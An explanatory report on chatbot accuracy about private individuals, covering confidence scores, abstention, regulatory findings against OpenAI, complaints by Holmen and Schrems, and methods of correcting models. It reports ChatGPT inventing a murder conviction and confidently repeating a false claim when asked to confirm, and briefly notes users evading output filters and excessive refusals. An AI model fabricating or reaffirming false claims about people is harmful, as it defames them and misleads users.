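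The European Broadcasting Union's finding that AI assistants misrepresented the news in 45% of cases looks much worse partly because it counts whole answers rather than single claims, but that can't explain the whole difference. If 1% of claims were false, independently of one another, an answer would need about 60 claims to have a 45% chance of containing an error, and few answers about the news are that long. The two tests also used different systems and defined errors differently. Retrieval evidently works much better in some conditions than in others.

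Retrieval would help Ms Gray if the search found the newspaper article with her birthday or a recent page showing that she had left the council, but not if it returned pages about another Helen Gray or a mistaken article. A link to the source at least lets the user check the answer. Retrieval also makes the deployer's own files more important. If the association's chatbot answers from its rent records, it will repeat the wrong £950 payment in Ms Adler's file, which the association can correct but the developer cannot.

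### Confidence scores

A confidence score is a system's estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers about people, each with a score of 90%, and 900 are right. The scores are well calibrated overall. But if 900 of the 1,000 answers are about celebrities and 882 of those are right, then only 18 of the 100 answers about private individuals are right. A user who asked about a private individual would see a score of 90% on an answer that had an 18% chance of being right.

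One test that the EDPS tells institutions to request from suppliers could reveal this problem. It compares a model's outputs with reality to see whether statistical accuracy is similar across different groups. The EDPS presents it as a test for bias and does not mention people with little public presence as a group, although they may be the group that most needs the test when the model is a chatbot.

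Today's confidence scores may be unreliable even on average, because the training that turns a base model into a chatbot tends to make it less well calibrated. Scores based on whether a model repeats its answer can also catch a birthday that changes each time the model is asked, but may miss a false accusation that appears on many websites, because the model may repeat it every time.

When the scores are good, they can help readers, who judge a model's accuracy better when its wording expresses uncertainty. They help Ms Gray less. "Probably 3 September" is less misleading than "3 September", but it still connects her with the wrong date, and the next person to copy the answer may leave out "probably".

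### Training models to decline

A chatbot can also decline to answer when its confidence is low, which is the purpose of the thresholds in the Swedish guidance. The best evidence for this approach is the 2026 experiment in which a model answered each question twice and declined if the two answers disagreed. For Gemini 3 Pro, this check removed almost two wrong answers for every right one. The error rate among the questions it answered fell from 28% to 13%.

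That result came from a safeguard around the model. Developers can also train the model itself to decline, and Artificial Analysis's 2026 results suggest that some do this much more effectively than others. Neither test covered private individuals like Ms Gray.

Declining to answer suits her case better than the other two measures, because it needs no correct source and leaves no false date behind. It is less suitable for public figures, because a chatbot that refused every question about a mayor's conduct in office would withhold true information from voters as well as false. Li and colleagues worry that pressure for accuracy could push companies towards safe answers at the expense of dissenting views, and excessive refusals would be an example of this.

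A developer could partly address the problem by setting a higher threshold where an error would cause more harm. A three-point penalty for wrong answers gives a threshold of 75%, which may be reasonable for the year an actor's first film appeared. In general, a penalty of c points gives a threshold of c/(1 + c), so a 99-point penalty for a wrong answer about a criminal conviction would raise the threshold to 99%. None of these regulators has proposed such figures, though the idea agrees with the ICO's view that data used for significant decisions require more care. The thresholds would work only if the probabilities were well calibrated for the people in question.

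A deployer can add retrieval, filters or a double check to a model it has bought, but it usually has little control over how the developer trained the model to handle uncertainty. The housing association should therefore ask its supplier how often the model declines to answer questions about people who are not famous, and how often it gets them wrong. If the supplier has never measured this, the association could run its own test with tenants' records, since it already knows the correct answers.

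## What have investigations of ChatGPT found about accuracy?

When Canadian regulators asked OpenAI how often ChatGPT was right about people, the company had no test results to give them for the models under investigation. In May 2026, three of the four regulators found that OpenAI had breached the accuracy rules in their laws. Italy's regulator had raised the same problem in 2023 but later passed the question to Ireland, where complaints about ChatGPT's accuracy were still pending in late 2026.

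### The Italian orders of 2023

The Italian case began with a data breach on 20 March 2023, when some ChatGPT users could see the titles of other people's conversations, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*. Ten days later, the Garante's president issued an emergency order that temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. Besides the breach, the Garante raised the problem that ChatGPT did not always give users accurate information.

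On 11 April the Garante set conditions for suspending the ban. The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) lists nine measures. The third required OpenAI to put a tool on its website through which people could "request and obtain rectification" of personal data that ChatGPT had got wrong when generating text. If the state of the technology made this impossible, OpenAI had to let them have their data erased instead. It had until 30 April to carry out this measure and six others.

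The tool had to be open to people who did not use ChatGPT, so an Italian Ms Gray could have asked OpenAI to correct her birthday, but only after learning that the chatbot was giving people the wrong one. None of the nine measures required OpenAI to check how often ChatGPT was wrong about people, or to reduce its errors before anyone complained. The ninth was an information campaign in the Italian media to tell people that OpenAI had probably collected their data and that they could have it erased. The Garante later found that OpenAI had not agreed the campaign with it and that the company's efforts were unlikely to reach the general public.

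According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, the ban led OpenAI to introduce a privacy notice, a way to opt out of training and an age check within weeks. These changes gave people more information and choice, but did not in themselves make ChatGPT's answers about people more accurate.

### Why the Italian fine did not cover accuracy

In January 2024 the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (the Garante) formally charged OpenAI with several breaches of the GDPR. One charge was that ChatGPT was producing inaccurate outputs on 30 March 2023, contrary to the accuracy principle. The Garante set out OpenAI's defence in its decision no. 755 of 2 November 2024.

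OpenAI replied that it had told users from the start, in notices, help articles and a pop-up window, not to treat ChatGPT as an accurate source. It said it also removed unreliable text before training, trained its models to refuse requests for private information, and let people report errors and ask for corrections. It argued that nobody could make a language model 100% accurate, and that it was trying to improve accuracy to make ChatGPT more useful, not because people should rely on it for facts.

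The Garante drew on the EDPB taskforce's view that warnings do not release a company from the accuracy duty. It did not decide whether OpenAI's other measures met that duty, and called the legal question far from resolved. Because OpenAI had described its accuracy work as in constant development, the Garante classed the alleged breach as continuing and still under way on 15 February 2024, when Ireland's DPC became OpenAI's lead authority. The Garante therefore concluded that it could not rule on accuracy and sent that part of the file to the DPC.

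The Garante kept the charges about conduct that it considered finished before February 2024, and fined OpenAI for those. It lost the accuracy charge because ChatGPT's false answers had continued past that date. Oddly, this reasoning implies that the Garante could have punished OpenAI for the earlier false answers if OpenAI had put an end to them in 2023.

The €15 million fine covered five other matters. OpenAI had not notified the Garante of the data breach, had not shown that it identified a legal ground for training before it began, had not informed people properly, lacked age checks, and had not carried out the information campaign as ordered. Chiara's (2025) summary of the decision mistakenly includes Article 5(1)(d), the accuracy principle, among the provisions that the Garante found OpenAI to have breached. The Garante had charged OpenAI with that breach and discussed it at length,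 but did not include it in the list of established breaches, so the decision is not proof that ChatGPT violated the accuracy principle.

### The Rome judgment and the lead-authority rule

In a cross-border GDPR case, the lead authority makes the binding decisions in cooperation with the other regulators concerned. A company with no establishment in the EU has no lead authority, so each national regulator can act for its own territory.

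OpenAI was in that position when it launched ChatGPT. It later told an Italian court that it had set up its Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the emergency order. The subsidiary was due to take over services such as ChatGPT for European residents on 15 February 2024, according to ITPro's *OpenAI’s Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny*. The DPC formally recognised it as OpenAI's EU establishment that same day. The Italian case was already under way by then, and the GDPR does not expressly cover a company that gains a lead authority partway through a case.

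OpenAI challenged the Garante's decision on ten grounds, the first being that the Garante no longer had the power to take it. Both sides relied on a 2019 opinion by the EDPB about companies that set up in the EU during an investigation. The Garante read the opinion as transferring only continuing breaches to the new lead authority and leaving completed breaches with the regulator that had started the case. On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026) sided with OpenAI and annulled the decision.

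The judge noted that, according to the EDPB, any pending case moves to the new lead authority unless a regulator has already taken its final decision. The Garante relied on a passage describing the opinion's subject as "mainly" continuing breaches, but the judge took "mainly" to imply that the opinion covered other breaches too. The judge also objected that, under the Garante's distinction between continuing and other breaches, a court would have to examine the nature of a breach before it knew which regulator was allowed to examine it. The distinction could also split a single case between two regulators, as it had here. In the judge's view, the Garante had lawfully opened its proceedings in January 2024 but should have passed all of them to Dublin the following month.

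After deciding this, the judge did not consider the other nine grounds, so the judgment neither clears OpenAI of the charges nor confirms any of them. It has little practical effect on accuracy, because the Garante had already sent that charge to Ireland. But the Garante's decision no longer stands, so its remarks on false outputs now only show how one regulator approached the question.

### The Canadian investigation

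Canadian regulators examined accuracy in much more detail. The federal privacy commissioner opened a case in April 2023 after a complaint about consent, and the following month joined the regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta in a wider investigation. They interviewed OpenAI's employees, took written evidence and tested ChatGPT in the federal office's laboratory between November 2023 and May 2024. They published their findings on 6 May 2026 in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC*.

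The findings cover only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT when the investigation began. OpenAI retired GPT-3.5 in July 2024 and GPT-4 in April 2025, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026). The regulators did not assess later models, although they considered safeguards OpenAI had since added. They also did not examine how other companies use OpenAI's models in their own products.

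OpenAI argued that Canadian law did not apply to answers that people use for personal or domestic purposes. The regulators replied that the exemption for such uses protects individuals, not an organisation that runs a commercial service for them. The GDPR's household exemption has the same limit.

### What OpenAI could show about accuracy

The broadest figures available came from nine internal tests in subjects such as history, mathematics and computer code. GPT-4 was right about 70 to 80% of the time, depending on the subject, and GPT-3.5 scored 19 percentage points lower on average. From these results, the regulators concluded that 20 to 50% of ChatGPT's answers were inaccurate, depending on the model and subject. The regulators seem to have reached the upper figure by adding the 19-point difference to GPT-4's 30% error rate in its weakest subjects.

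OpenAI objected that the tests were not meant to measure ChatGPT's overall accuracy or its accuracy about people. The objection is fair, and the range of 20 to 50% does not measure how often ChatGPT made false statements about individuals. But the objection did not help OpenAI much, because the regulators then asked for a figure about individuals.

In reply, OpenAI cited an outside study in which ChatGPT had a hallucination rate of 3%, the lowest among the leading services. In its Italian defence, it had also cited a study with the same ranking. The regulators noted that the study had tested only how well models summarise a document they are given. A model can summarise an article about Ms Gray accurately and still invent her birthday when asked for it without the article. After further questions, OpenAI confirmed that it had never assessed the general accuracy of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4's output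 about people.

The regulators also noted that much of the models' training text came from social media and discussion forums, where people express opinions about others that may be biased or false. They thought such sources were poorly suited to a system that answers factual questions. The regulators mentioned press reports of ChatGPT falsely accusing people of bribery and sexual harassment, but used press material as illustration, not as evidence for their findings.

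These findings do not establish how often ChatGPT was wrong about people, only that OpenAI did not know. This counted against the company because it had to show that it had taken reasonable steps, and the regulators also treated it as a failure of accountability. They quoted an OpenAI co-founder who had said of the 2022 launch that "the model likes to fabricate things", and that limited tests had suggested ChatGPT was a bit more factual than rival models. OpenAI did not dispute the quotation but argued that the regulators should not rely on it. OpenAI could not have learned from a comparison with rivals whether ChatGPT was accurate enough to answer questions about private individuals.

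### What users could find out for themselves

Canadian federal law, much like the GDPR, requires personal information to be accurate enough for its purpose. OpenAI described its general purpose as producing relevant text by predicting the next word, but the regulators looked instead at what OpenAI let people do with ChatGPT. Its policies prohibited automating high-stakes employment decisions without human review, but allowed people to use ChatGPT's answers to support such decisions. They also allowed users to ask for somebody's biography. This approach resembles the view that a company should answer for the uses it permits or should expect, not only for its stated purpose.

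The regulators accepted that ChatGPT's answers need not be 100% accurate. They gave the example that writing a wedding speech requires less accuracy than assessing an application for a job or a home. Because users choose what to use ChatGPT for, the regulators reasoned that users must be able to tell whether it is accurate enough for their purpose, but OpenAI had not made this possible.

The warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes appeared in small grey type below the box where users enter questions, not beside the answer. The models sometimes added their own caution, such as advice to check the news, but in some tests they did so only in the first reply. GPT-3.5 never gave sources, and GPT-4 gave them only when it searched the web. In one test, ChatGPT wrongly stated that an academic had taken part in a research project. When the investigators asked it to confirm this, it confidently repeated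 the claim. Without a source, a user could not have known whether the claim came from a website or was invented.

When the investigators asked both models the same questions, GPT-4 with web search disclosed more personal information than GPT-3.5. A link lets a user check a fact about Ms Gray, but the search may also bring up facts about her that the user would not otherwise have received. The regulators welcomed sources as long as OpenAI provided them in a way that protects privacy.

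The four shortcomings that the Canadian regulators listed all concern what users could know. OpenAI had not warned users prominently, had not established how accurate ChatGPT was about people, had not made clear that users needed to check its answers, and often gave them no way to do so. This is a rather narrow reading of the accuracy duty compared with the EDPB taskforce's view that transparency alone is not enough. But the regulators also wanted OpenAI to measure and publish how accurate ChatGPT is about people, which requires far more than a short disclaimer. Publishing a poor figure would also give OpenAI a commercial reason to improve.

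### Four laws and their different results

The regulators shared their evidence but applied four different laws. Their formal conclusions differ, although the opening of their accuracy chapter gives the impression that all of them found a breach.

| Law | Duty of accuracy | Conclusion on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Canada (federal) | Information must be as accurate as necessary for the purposes for which it is to be used | Breach |
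| Alberta | Reasonable effort to make information accurate, as far as is reasonable for the organisation's purposes | Breach |
| British Columbia | Reasonable effort, if the organisation is likely to use the information for a decision affecting the person or to disclose it to another organisation | Breach where someone used outputs for such a decision or OpenAI disclosed them to another organisation |
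| Quebec | Information must be accurate when used for a decision about the person | No breach found |

Quebec's regulator reached a different conclusion because it found too little evidence that ChatGPT had used inaccurate information to make decisions about people. It still encouraged OpenAI to follow the recommendations on accuracy. British Columbia's regulator reached a conditional conclusion and did not name any person or decision it applied to.

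If ChatGPT falsely told an employer that a job applicant, Daniel Marsh, had a fraud conviction, British Columbia's rule would probably apply, because OpenAI would have disclosed the claim to another organisation. Quebec's rule applies when someone uses the information to make a decision about the person, so the employer would have a duty of accuracy, but it would be harder to show that OpenAI had one. If a neighbour received the same answer and repeated it to the whole street, neither rule would clearly apply, however much it harmed Marsh.

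Tying accuracy requirements to decisions, as Indian law also does, suits credit scores better than chatbots, because a chatbot's false accusation can ruin someone's reputation even if nobody makes a formal decision based on it.

### What OpenAI changed and promised

OpenAI disagreed with the findings but described several new safeguards and agreed to add more. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada then declared the accuracy complaint "well-founded and conditionally resolved" under federal law. This means that OpenAI had breached the law, but the federal office will consider the matter settled if the company keeps its promises. The office described its reading of the law as pragmatic and flexible, balancing people's privacy against businesses' need to use personal information. The Alberta and British Columbia regulators did not declare the accuracy issue resolved. They also held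 that OpenAI did not have, and could not obtain, valid consent for the personal information it had scraped from the web.

OpenAI's measures fall short of what the regulators had first recommended.

| Recommendation on accuracy | What OpenAI had done or promised by May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Test how accurate ChatGPT's statements about people are | Published PersonQA results for several models and other factual tests for GPT-5 |
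| Show users the measured level of accuracy more prominently | Published results in technical documents, and promised a blog post linking to its article "Does ChatGPT tell the truth?" |
| Always link to sources for personal information, or mark facts that have none | Added web search with links, which users can switch on and which the system sometimes starts by itself |

The federal office acknowledged that OpenAI's commitments differed in many respects from its recommendations, and judged them by whether they met the same aims. It accepted that links help users check facts, but noted that web search is not always active and so does not fully resolve its concerns about inaccurate answers.

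The new test results provide limited information about accuracy. On PersonQA, the models' accuracy ranged from 15.5% to 70%, with an average of 41%, which the regulators called relatively low. These figures do not separate wrong answers from questions a model declined to answer. The GPT-5 tests are more useful because they measure how many claims are false. On one set of questions, which includes "Who is Xochitl Gomez?" (an actress), 1.4% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were false without web search and 0.8% with it. The model did similarly well with search when it wrote biographies. But those biographies were of notable figures, and the federal office accepted the test results without comparable results for people with little public presence.

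OpenAI also told the regulators that it had built a tool to mask the names, phone numbers and other identifying details of private individuals in its training text. This should stop a model from learning a false rumour about a named tenant, but it would also stop the model from learning a true fact. If the tool masked Ms Gray's name in the only article that gives her birthday, a model could not connect her with 14 May and might still invent another date. Masking therefore improves accuracy about private people only if the model also declines to answer or searches when someone asks about them.

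Some of OpenAI's commitments were due three or six months after the findings, the last of them in November 2026. Within six months, OpenAI was to tell users who download their data how to challenge the data's accuracy. It was also to test a safeguard that makes its models refuse requests for the names or birth dates of public figures' children, unless the children are public figures themselves. It must send the regulators quarterly reports with evidence until it has met every commitment. None of the commitments sets a maximum error rate.

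### The complaint of Arve Hjalmar Holmen

On 20 March 2025, noyb (2025) lodged a complaint with Datatilsynet, the Norwegian regulator, on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, who is not a public figure and has never been accused of a crime. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, and tried to murder the third. It also said that the boys had been found in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020, and that a court had sentenced him to 21 years in prison.

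All of this was false except for some personal details. Holmen comes from Trondheim and has three sons, and according to noyb the age gap between the two invented victims was very close to the real one. These details make it hard to argue that the answer was about someone else with the same name, and they make the story more believable to people who know him. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* reports that Holmen said he was most scared that someone could read it "and believe it to be true".

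The correct details in ChatGPT's answer about Holmen do not show how the false story arose. ChatGPT could have named Trondheim because it is one of Norway's largest cities and Holmen's name is Norwegian, or because its training data included a page about him. In an earlier case, ChatGPT described a court reporter as a criminal because, according to heise online, it had mixed him up with the cases he wrote about. Nobody has found a similar link for Holmen. The story's origin may not matter much for his complaint, because the answer is about him and is false either way.

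When Holmen complained to OpenAI, he received a standard reply that did not address his case. In his complaint to the regulator, he asks it to order OpenAI to delete the false output and adjust the model so that it produces accurate results about him. He also asks the regulator to temporarily limit the processing of his data, and suggests a fine.

The complaint argues briefly that the output was false, that OpenAI should have taken every reasonable step to ensure accuracy, and that it therefore breached the accuracy principle. It does not identify a reasonable step that OpenAI failed to take. On the ICO's reading of the principle, one false answer would not prove a breach. noyb also treats OpenAI's warning that answers may not accurately reflect real people as an admission that its models cannot comply with the law. That would follow only if the law required perfect accuracy, and British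 and Canadian regulators agree that it does not.

Holmen's better argument is the seriousness of the accusation. The ICO expects more care where an error could do serious harm, and few statements harm a private person more than a false claim that they were convicted of murder. A developer could reasonably train its model not to describe anyone as a murderer unless the model has found a reliable source. Because the controller has to demonstrate compliance, OpenAI would have to explain why its safeguards did not prevent this answer, which a standard reply to Holmen does not do.

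noyb accepts that ChatGPT may be less likely to repeat the story since OpenAI added web search, though the original conversation remained. A regulator may therefore have to judge a statement that the current product no longer makes. If the breach is in the past, an order to adjust the model would have little left to correct, but a regulator could still decide whether OpenAI had taken reasonable steps at the time.

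### The cases in Ireland

noyb wanted Norway to decide the complaint. It directed the complaint at OpenAI's American company, OpenAI OpCo, and argued that the Irish subsidiary made no important decisions about the model. A search on LinkedIn had found only 22 employees in Dublin, most of them in sales or customer support. The argument did not keep the case in Oslo. By 30 June 2025 noyb recorded in its own case log that the DPC had become the lead authority. The Court of Rome later also treated the Irish subsidiary as OpenAI's only EU establishment, without discussing where in the company people make decisions about the model.

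In October 2026, Jansen confirmed in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that the DPC was handling the Holmen complaint. noyb still listed it as pending in November, 20 months after filing. The DPC has also received the accuracy charge that the Garante could not decide and a 2024 complaint about a wrong date of birth. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* listed the 2024 complaint as pending in December 2025.

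The DPC has closed at least one complaint about OpenAI, but it concerned access to data rather than accuracy. In June 2023, a person in the Netherlands asked OpenAI for a copy of all the personal data about them that it had used for training. Dissatisfied with the reply, they complained to the Dutch regulator, which passed the case to the DPC. According to the Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025), OpenAI said it does not organise its training text by person and has no index for finding everything about someone. It could search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, but had not found the complainant's. It promised to filter their verified details out of future training.

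If OpenAI cannot find everything its training text contains about Ms Gray, she cannot check whether all of it is accurate. When ChatGPT gives a false answer about her, she may also be unable to tell whether the error came from a false source or from the model itself.

The Dutch case also shows that a complaint can end without a legal ruling. The complainant was still unhappy in October 2024 but did not respond when the DPC later asked whether they were satisfied with the outcome, so the DPC treated the matter as settled. If OpenAI settled with Holmen, his case could end in a similar way, and other people would still not know what the accuracy principle requires.

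In September 2026 the Data Protection Commission (DPC) published *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, an account of five years of supervising AI. Its chapter of observations on AI has separate sections on transparency, legal grounds, the right to object, data minimisation, children and automated decisions, but none on accuracy. This gives companies little indication of how the DPC will decide the pending complaints. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, regulators across Europe have published a great deal of guidance on AI but taken almost no formal enforcement action.

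### How the regulators' approaches compare

The treatment of the false murder story about Holmen depends heavily on the approach a regulator takes. The table applies each of the approaches above to the story. The results are inferences from the regulators' reasoning, since none of them has ruled on it.

| Approach | When would the false story be a problem for OpenAI? | What would help Holmen? |
|---|---|---|
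| Italy's order of April 2023 | As soon as he asked for a correction | A correction, or erasure of his data if correction was impossible |
| Canadian federal law and Alberta | If OpenAI had not taken reasonable steps, such as testing accuracy about people and letting users check | Better information for whoever reads the story |
| British Columbia | If OpenAI disclosed it to another organisation, or someone used it for a decision about him | The same |
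| Quebec | If someone used it for a decision about him | A duty on the person or company that took the decision |

Italy's order would have given him the most direct remedy, but only after he discovered the story. The Canadian findings are better suited to preventing false statements about people who never discover them, because a company has to test its system whether or not anyone complains. They do less for someone the system has already defamed. A regulator could require both testing before launch and correction of the errors people report afterwards, and the GDPR's wording supports both.

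The regulators' decisions give the DPC no measure of how much testing is enough. The Garante passed the question on before answering it, and the Canadian regulators never named an acceptable error rate for statements about people. A single rate would be hard to set because a wrong middle name and an invented murder would each count as one error. The DPC could more easily decide whether a company may let its chatbot accuse a private person of a serious crime without a source. Holmen's complaint raises that question, and an answer would help other providers even if the DPC said nothing about error rates in general.

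## Can a false statement produced by a model be corrected?

In his complaint, Holmen asks OpenAI to delete a story that ChatGPT may no longer produce. On 29 April 2024, noyb had filed an earlier complaint with the Austrian regulator on behalf of a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT kept getting wrong. OpenAI said it could not correct this smaller error. Max Schrems, the privacy campaigner who founded noyb, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the public figure. According to the complaint, his date of birth was not online. ChatGPT gave users wrong dates instead of indicating that it lacked the information.

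Schrems asked OpenAI to correct or erase the date. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), OpenAI refused because it had no way to correct the data. OpenAI said it could block answers to certain prompts, such as those containing his name, but this would also block everything else about him. It also argued that the factual accuracy of language models was still "an area of active research". noyb replied that a company may not use a system to generate data about people if the system cannot produce accurate results.

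Freedom of information gives OpenAI a good reason not to block Schrems's name. His lawsuits brought down two agreements on sending data from the EU to the United States, and users may well want to read about them. But nobody has an interest in receiving a wrong date of birth, so this argument applies only to true information about him.

The Austrian regulator tried to broker a settlement in May 2024 and decided in September that the case was not solely Austrian. The last entry in noyb's case log, as of December 2025, says that the Irish DPC assigned the complaint to a complaint-handling unit on 20 January 2025. OpenAI has since retired the models that ChatGPT used when Schrems complained, so a decision would help him only if it also covered the models that replaced them.

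### Rectification, erasure and notice

The rights he relies on are in the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016). Article 16 entitles a data subject to have inaccurate data rectified "without undue delay" and incomplete data completed, if necessary with a supplementary statement. Article 17 gives a right to erasure on six grounds, which include unlawful processing but not inaccuracy, though the accuracy principle requires controllers to erase or rectify inaccurate data. Unlike Article 16, Article 17 has an exception for processing necessary for freedom of expression and information.

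For Schrems, rectification and erasure could lead to different results. If ChatGPT gave his correct date of birth, the error would be rectified, but OpenAI would also be publishing a date he had kept offline. Erasure would leave users with no date, which he might prefer. A reply such as "His date of birth is not public" would replace a false statement with a true one without disclosing the date, so it could arguably count as rectification.

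Article 18 lets a person who disputes the accuracy of their data demand that the controller stop using the data, with a few exceptions, while it checks them. The controller may still store them. A chatbot provider therefore needs a way to withhold one fact about one person before it decides whether to correct it.

Under Article 19 the controller must also tell every recipient of the data about the correction or erasure, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Suppose 40 people asked a chatbot for Ms Gray's birthday and received wrong dates. According to OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), the company keeps saved conversations until users delete them, so it might be able to find the 40 users and write to them. But it would have to search other people's conversations, and a regulator might accept that this was disproportionate for a birthday, though the search would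 be much easier to justify if the chatbot had falsely said she was convicted of murder.

### Who has to prove that the statement is false?

In *TU and RE v Google*, two managers of an investment group asked Google to remove links to certain articles from searches for their names. The articles criticised the group's investment model, and the managers said that they contained false claims. Google replied that it did not know whether the claims were accurate. The Court of Justice ruled in December 2022, and its press release, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)* (2022), sets out who has to do what:

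- The person must show that the information, or a part of it that is not minor, is manifestly inaccurate. They need only supply evidence that one can reasonably expect them to find, and do not need a judgment against the publisher.
- The search engine must remove the link if the evidence is sufficient, but it does not have to investigate for itself. If the inaccuracy is not obvious, it can refuse, and the person can go to a regulator or a court.
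- Once the search engine learns of such proceedings, it must warn users about them.

The Court added that freedom of expression and information cannot count in favour of keeping the link if more than a minor part of the content is inaccurate.

A passport would be enough for Schrems to meet this test. Holmen has to prove that something never happened, but a certificate showing no convictions, or evidence that his sons are alive, should be enough.

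The ICO (2024) warns developers not to assume that rulings on search engines also apply to generative AI, because a search engine indexes existing information while a generative model creates something new. This difference probably weakens a chatbot provider's position. In the search engine cases, Google had not written the articles and could plausibly say it did not know the facts. When ChatGPT invents a birthday, no outside publisher made the claim and no journalist's freedom of expression is at stake.

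The Court set a similar standard of proof for Article 16 in *Deldits*, the case of the transgender refugee whom Hungary had registered as female. The asylum authority had refused to change the entry because he had not proved he had undergone surgery. Under the ruling, reproduced in the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU Case C-247/23 / Judgment* (2025), an authority may reasonably require relevant and sufficient evidence, but never proof of surgery. A medical certificate may be enough, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *GDPR and transgender identity* (2025).

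Hungary had no legal procedure for recognising a transgender person's identity, and the Court held that it could not use this gap to limit the right to rectification. noyb could argue by analogy that a company cannot rely on having built no way to correct its product. The analogy is imperfect because a state can create a procedure by passing a law, while a company may be unable to invent the technique it needs. However, the company chose to release the product without a way to correct it.

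### Correcting an answer that keeps changing

The Hungarian register held one entry, which an official could overwrite, whereas a chatbot may give a person's birthday as 3 September on Monday and 9 June on Tuesday. This inconsistency makes the falsehood easier to prove. If a chatbot gives three different birthdays for the same person, at least two are wrong, and the person can show this without documents proving the correct date.

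A correction to a chatbot's answers is hard to verify because one correct answer does not show that the wrong ones have stopped. Deleting a saved answer corrects only that copy, so a useful correction request has to cover every future answer that gives a wrong date for the same person, however users word the question. If a chatbot still gives a wrong date in 1% of attempts, someone who asks 100 times has a 37% chance of seeing no error. A tester would need about 300 attempts without an error to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, and would have to repeat them for other wordings and languages.

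Neither judgment says how rare a false statement must become before the controller has corrected it. In *Deldits* the question could not arise.

### Corrections that leave the model unchanged

The crudest method is to block a name, using a program that checks the model's output and stops the reply when the name appears. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) listed five names that ended any ChatGPT conversation. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor whom ChatGPT had falsely described as imprisoned for bribery, when he had actually exposed it. He threatened to sue, and in April 2023 OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements.

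Blocking a name stops the false claim, but it also blocks everything true about the person and everyone who shares the name. OpenAI also blocked "David Mayer" for a time, which the company said was a mistake. A teacher with a pupil of that name could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. An engineer showed that someone could interrupt another user's session by hiding the name in faint type in an image. The blocks did not apply to OpenAI's API, which other companies use to access its models, so their products could have kept repeating the claim about Hood.

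A narrower filter targets a single claim, such as a date of birth for Schrems. A second program, often another language model, checks each answer for that claim and removes it. OpenAI said in 2024 that it could not do this. That is harder to accept in 2026, since OpenAI has promised the Canadian regulators to test a safeguard that refuses requests for the birth dates of public figures' children. If it can withhold those birth dates, it can probably withhold Schrems's too.

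Such a filter can still miss a birthday that the chatbot expresses indirectly, for instance by giving his age on the day of a court ruling. Users may also get round it with carefully worded prompts, as civil-society groups told the ICO. Developers recommended filters to the ICO, but neither they nor the wider industry gave it clear and verifiable evidence about practical measures that would let people exercise their rights.

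Retrieval gives the model a correct source when it answers, which can replace the false statement instead of only suppressing it. noyb reports that ChatGPT stopped calling Holmen a murderer once it began searching the web for people. Browsing also reduced false claims in OpenAI's own tests of biographies. Neither result covers cases where no source exists. A web search for Schrems's birthday would have found nothing, so OpenAI would have to keep its own note for the model to read, such as "This person's date of birth is not public; do not state one." The correction would work only when the software retrieved the note and the model followed it.

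### Corrections that change the model

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a small set of new examples. OpenAI could write many versions of the question about Schrems's birthday, pair each with the right date or a refusal, and train the model until it gave that answer. noyb asks for fine-tuning in Holmen's case. The new training could also change other answers.

Fine-tuning has had mixed results in tests. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) tested corrections made one after another under realistic conditions. Models then gave the corrected answer 40.5% of the time with one fine-tuning method and 9.3% of the time on average with the other methods. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) got better results by training models on short stories that put each new fact in context. After five batches of corrections, the models had lost a modest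 part of the earlier ones, and their scores on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, had not fallen.

Editing is, in theory, more precise. Engineers identify the layers of the network that contribute most to an answer, such as the date that completes "Max Schrems was born on". They then calculate a change to those layers' parameters that makes the desired answer the most probable. After a good edit, the model must give the new answer to both the original question and rephrased versions of it, and its answers to related questions, such as the person's age, must be consistent with the new fact. Its answers about unrelated facts must stay the same.

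*Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2025) found that ROME, an editing method from 2022, did badly on all four measures. On one dataset, ROME produced the new answer in 30% of cases after a single edit and scored 18% on rephrased questions. When researchers made edits one after another, it scored zero on every measure.

Newer methods can handle one correction or a few dozen, but a company with many users will receive far more requests. In *Beyond Memorization* (2025), a test of medical facts, 100 successive edits with the MEMIT method left Llama models producing random punctuation and scoring zero on general knowledge and arithmetic. AlphaEdit, which restricts each change to protect other knowledge, preserved most abilities and had not reached its limit at 100 edits. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence* (2026)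 made 1,000 edits with five combinations of model and method, then tested the models on MMLU questions, on which guessing scores about 25%.

| Method and model | MMLU score after 1,000 edits |
|---|---|
| MEMIT on Qwen | 60.5% |
| AlphaEdit on Qwen | 27.5% |
| MEMIT on Mistral | 24.3% |
| Aggressive fine-tuning (LoRA) on Mistral | 21.3% |

Throughout these runs, the models gave the edited answers 100% of the time, even after they had lost their general knowledge. A company that tested only its corrections would have missed this loss.

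The same research found that edited models became worse at weighing a supplied document that conflicted with what they had learned, which would affect web search. If OpenAI edited Schrems's birthday and a reliable page later gave different information, the model might weigh that page less well than it would have before the edit.

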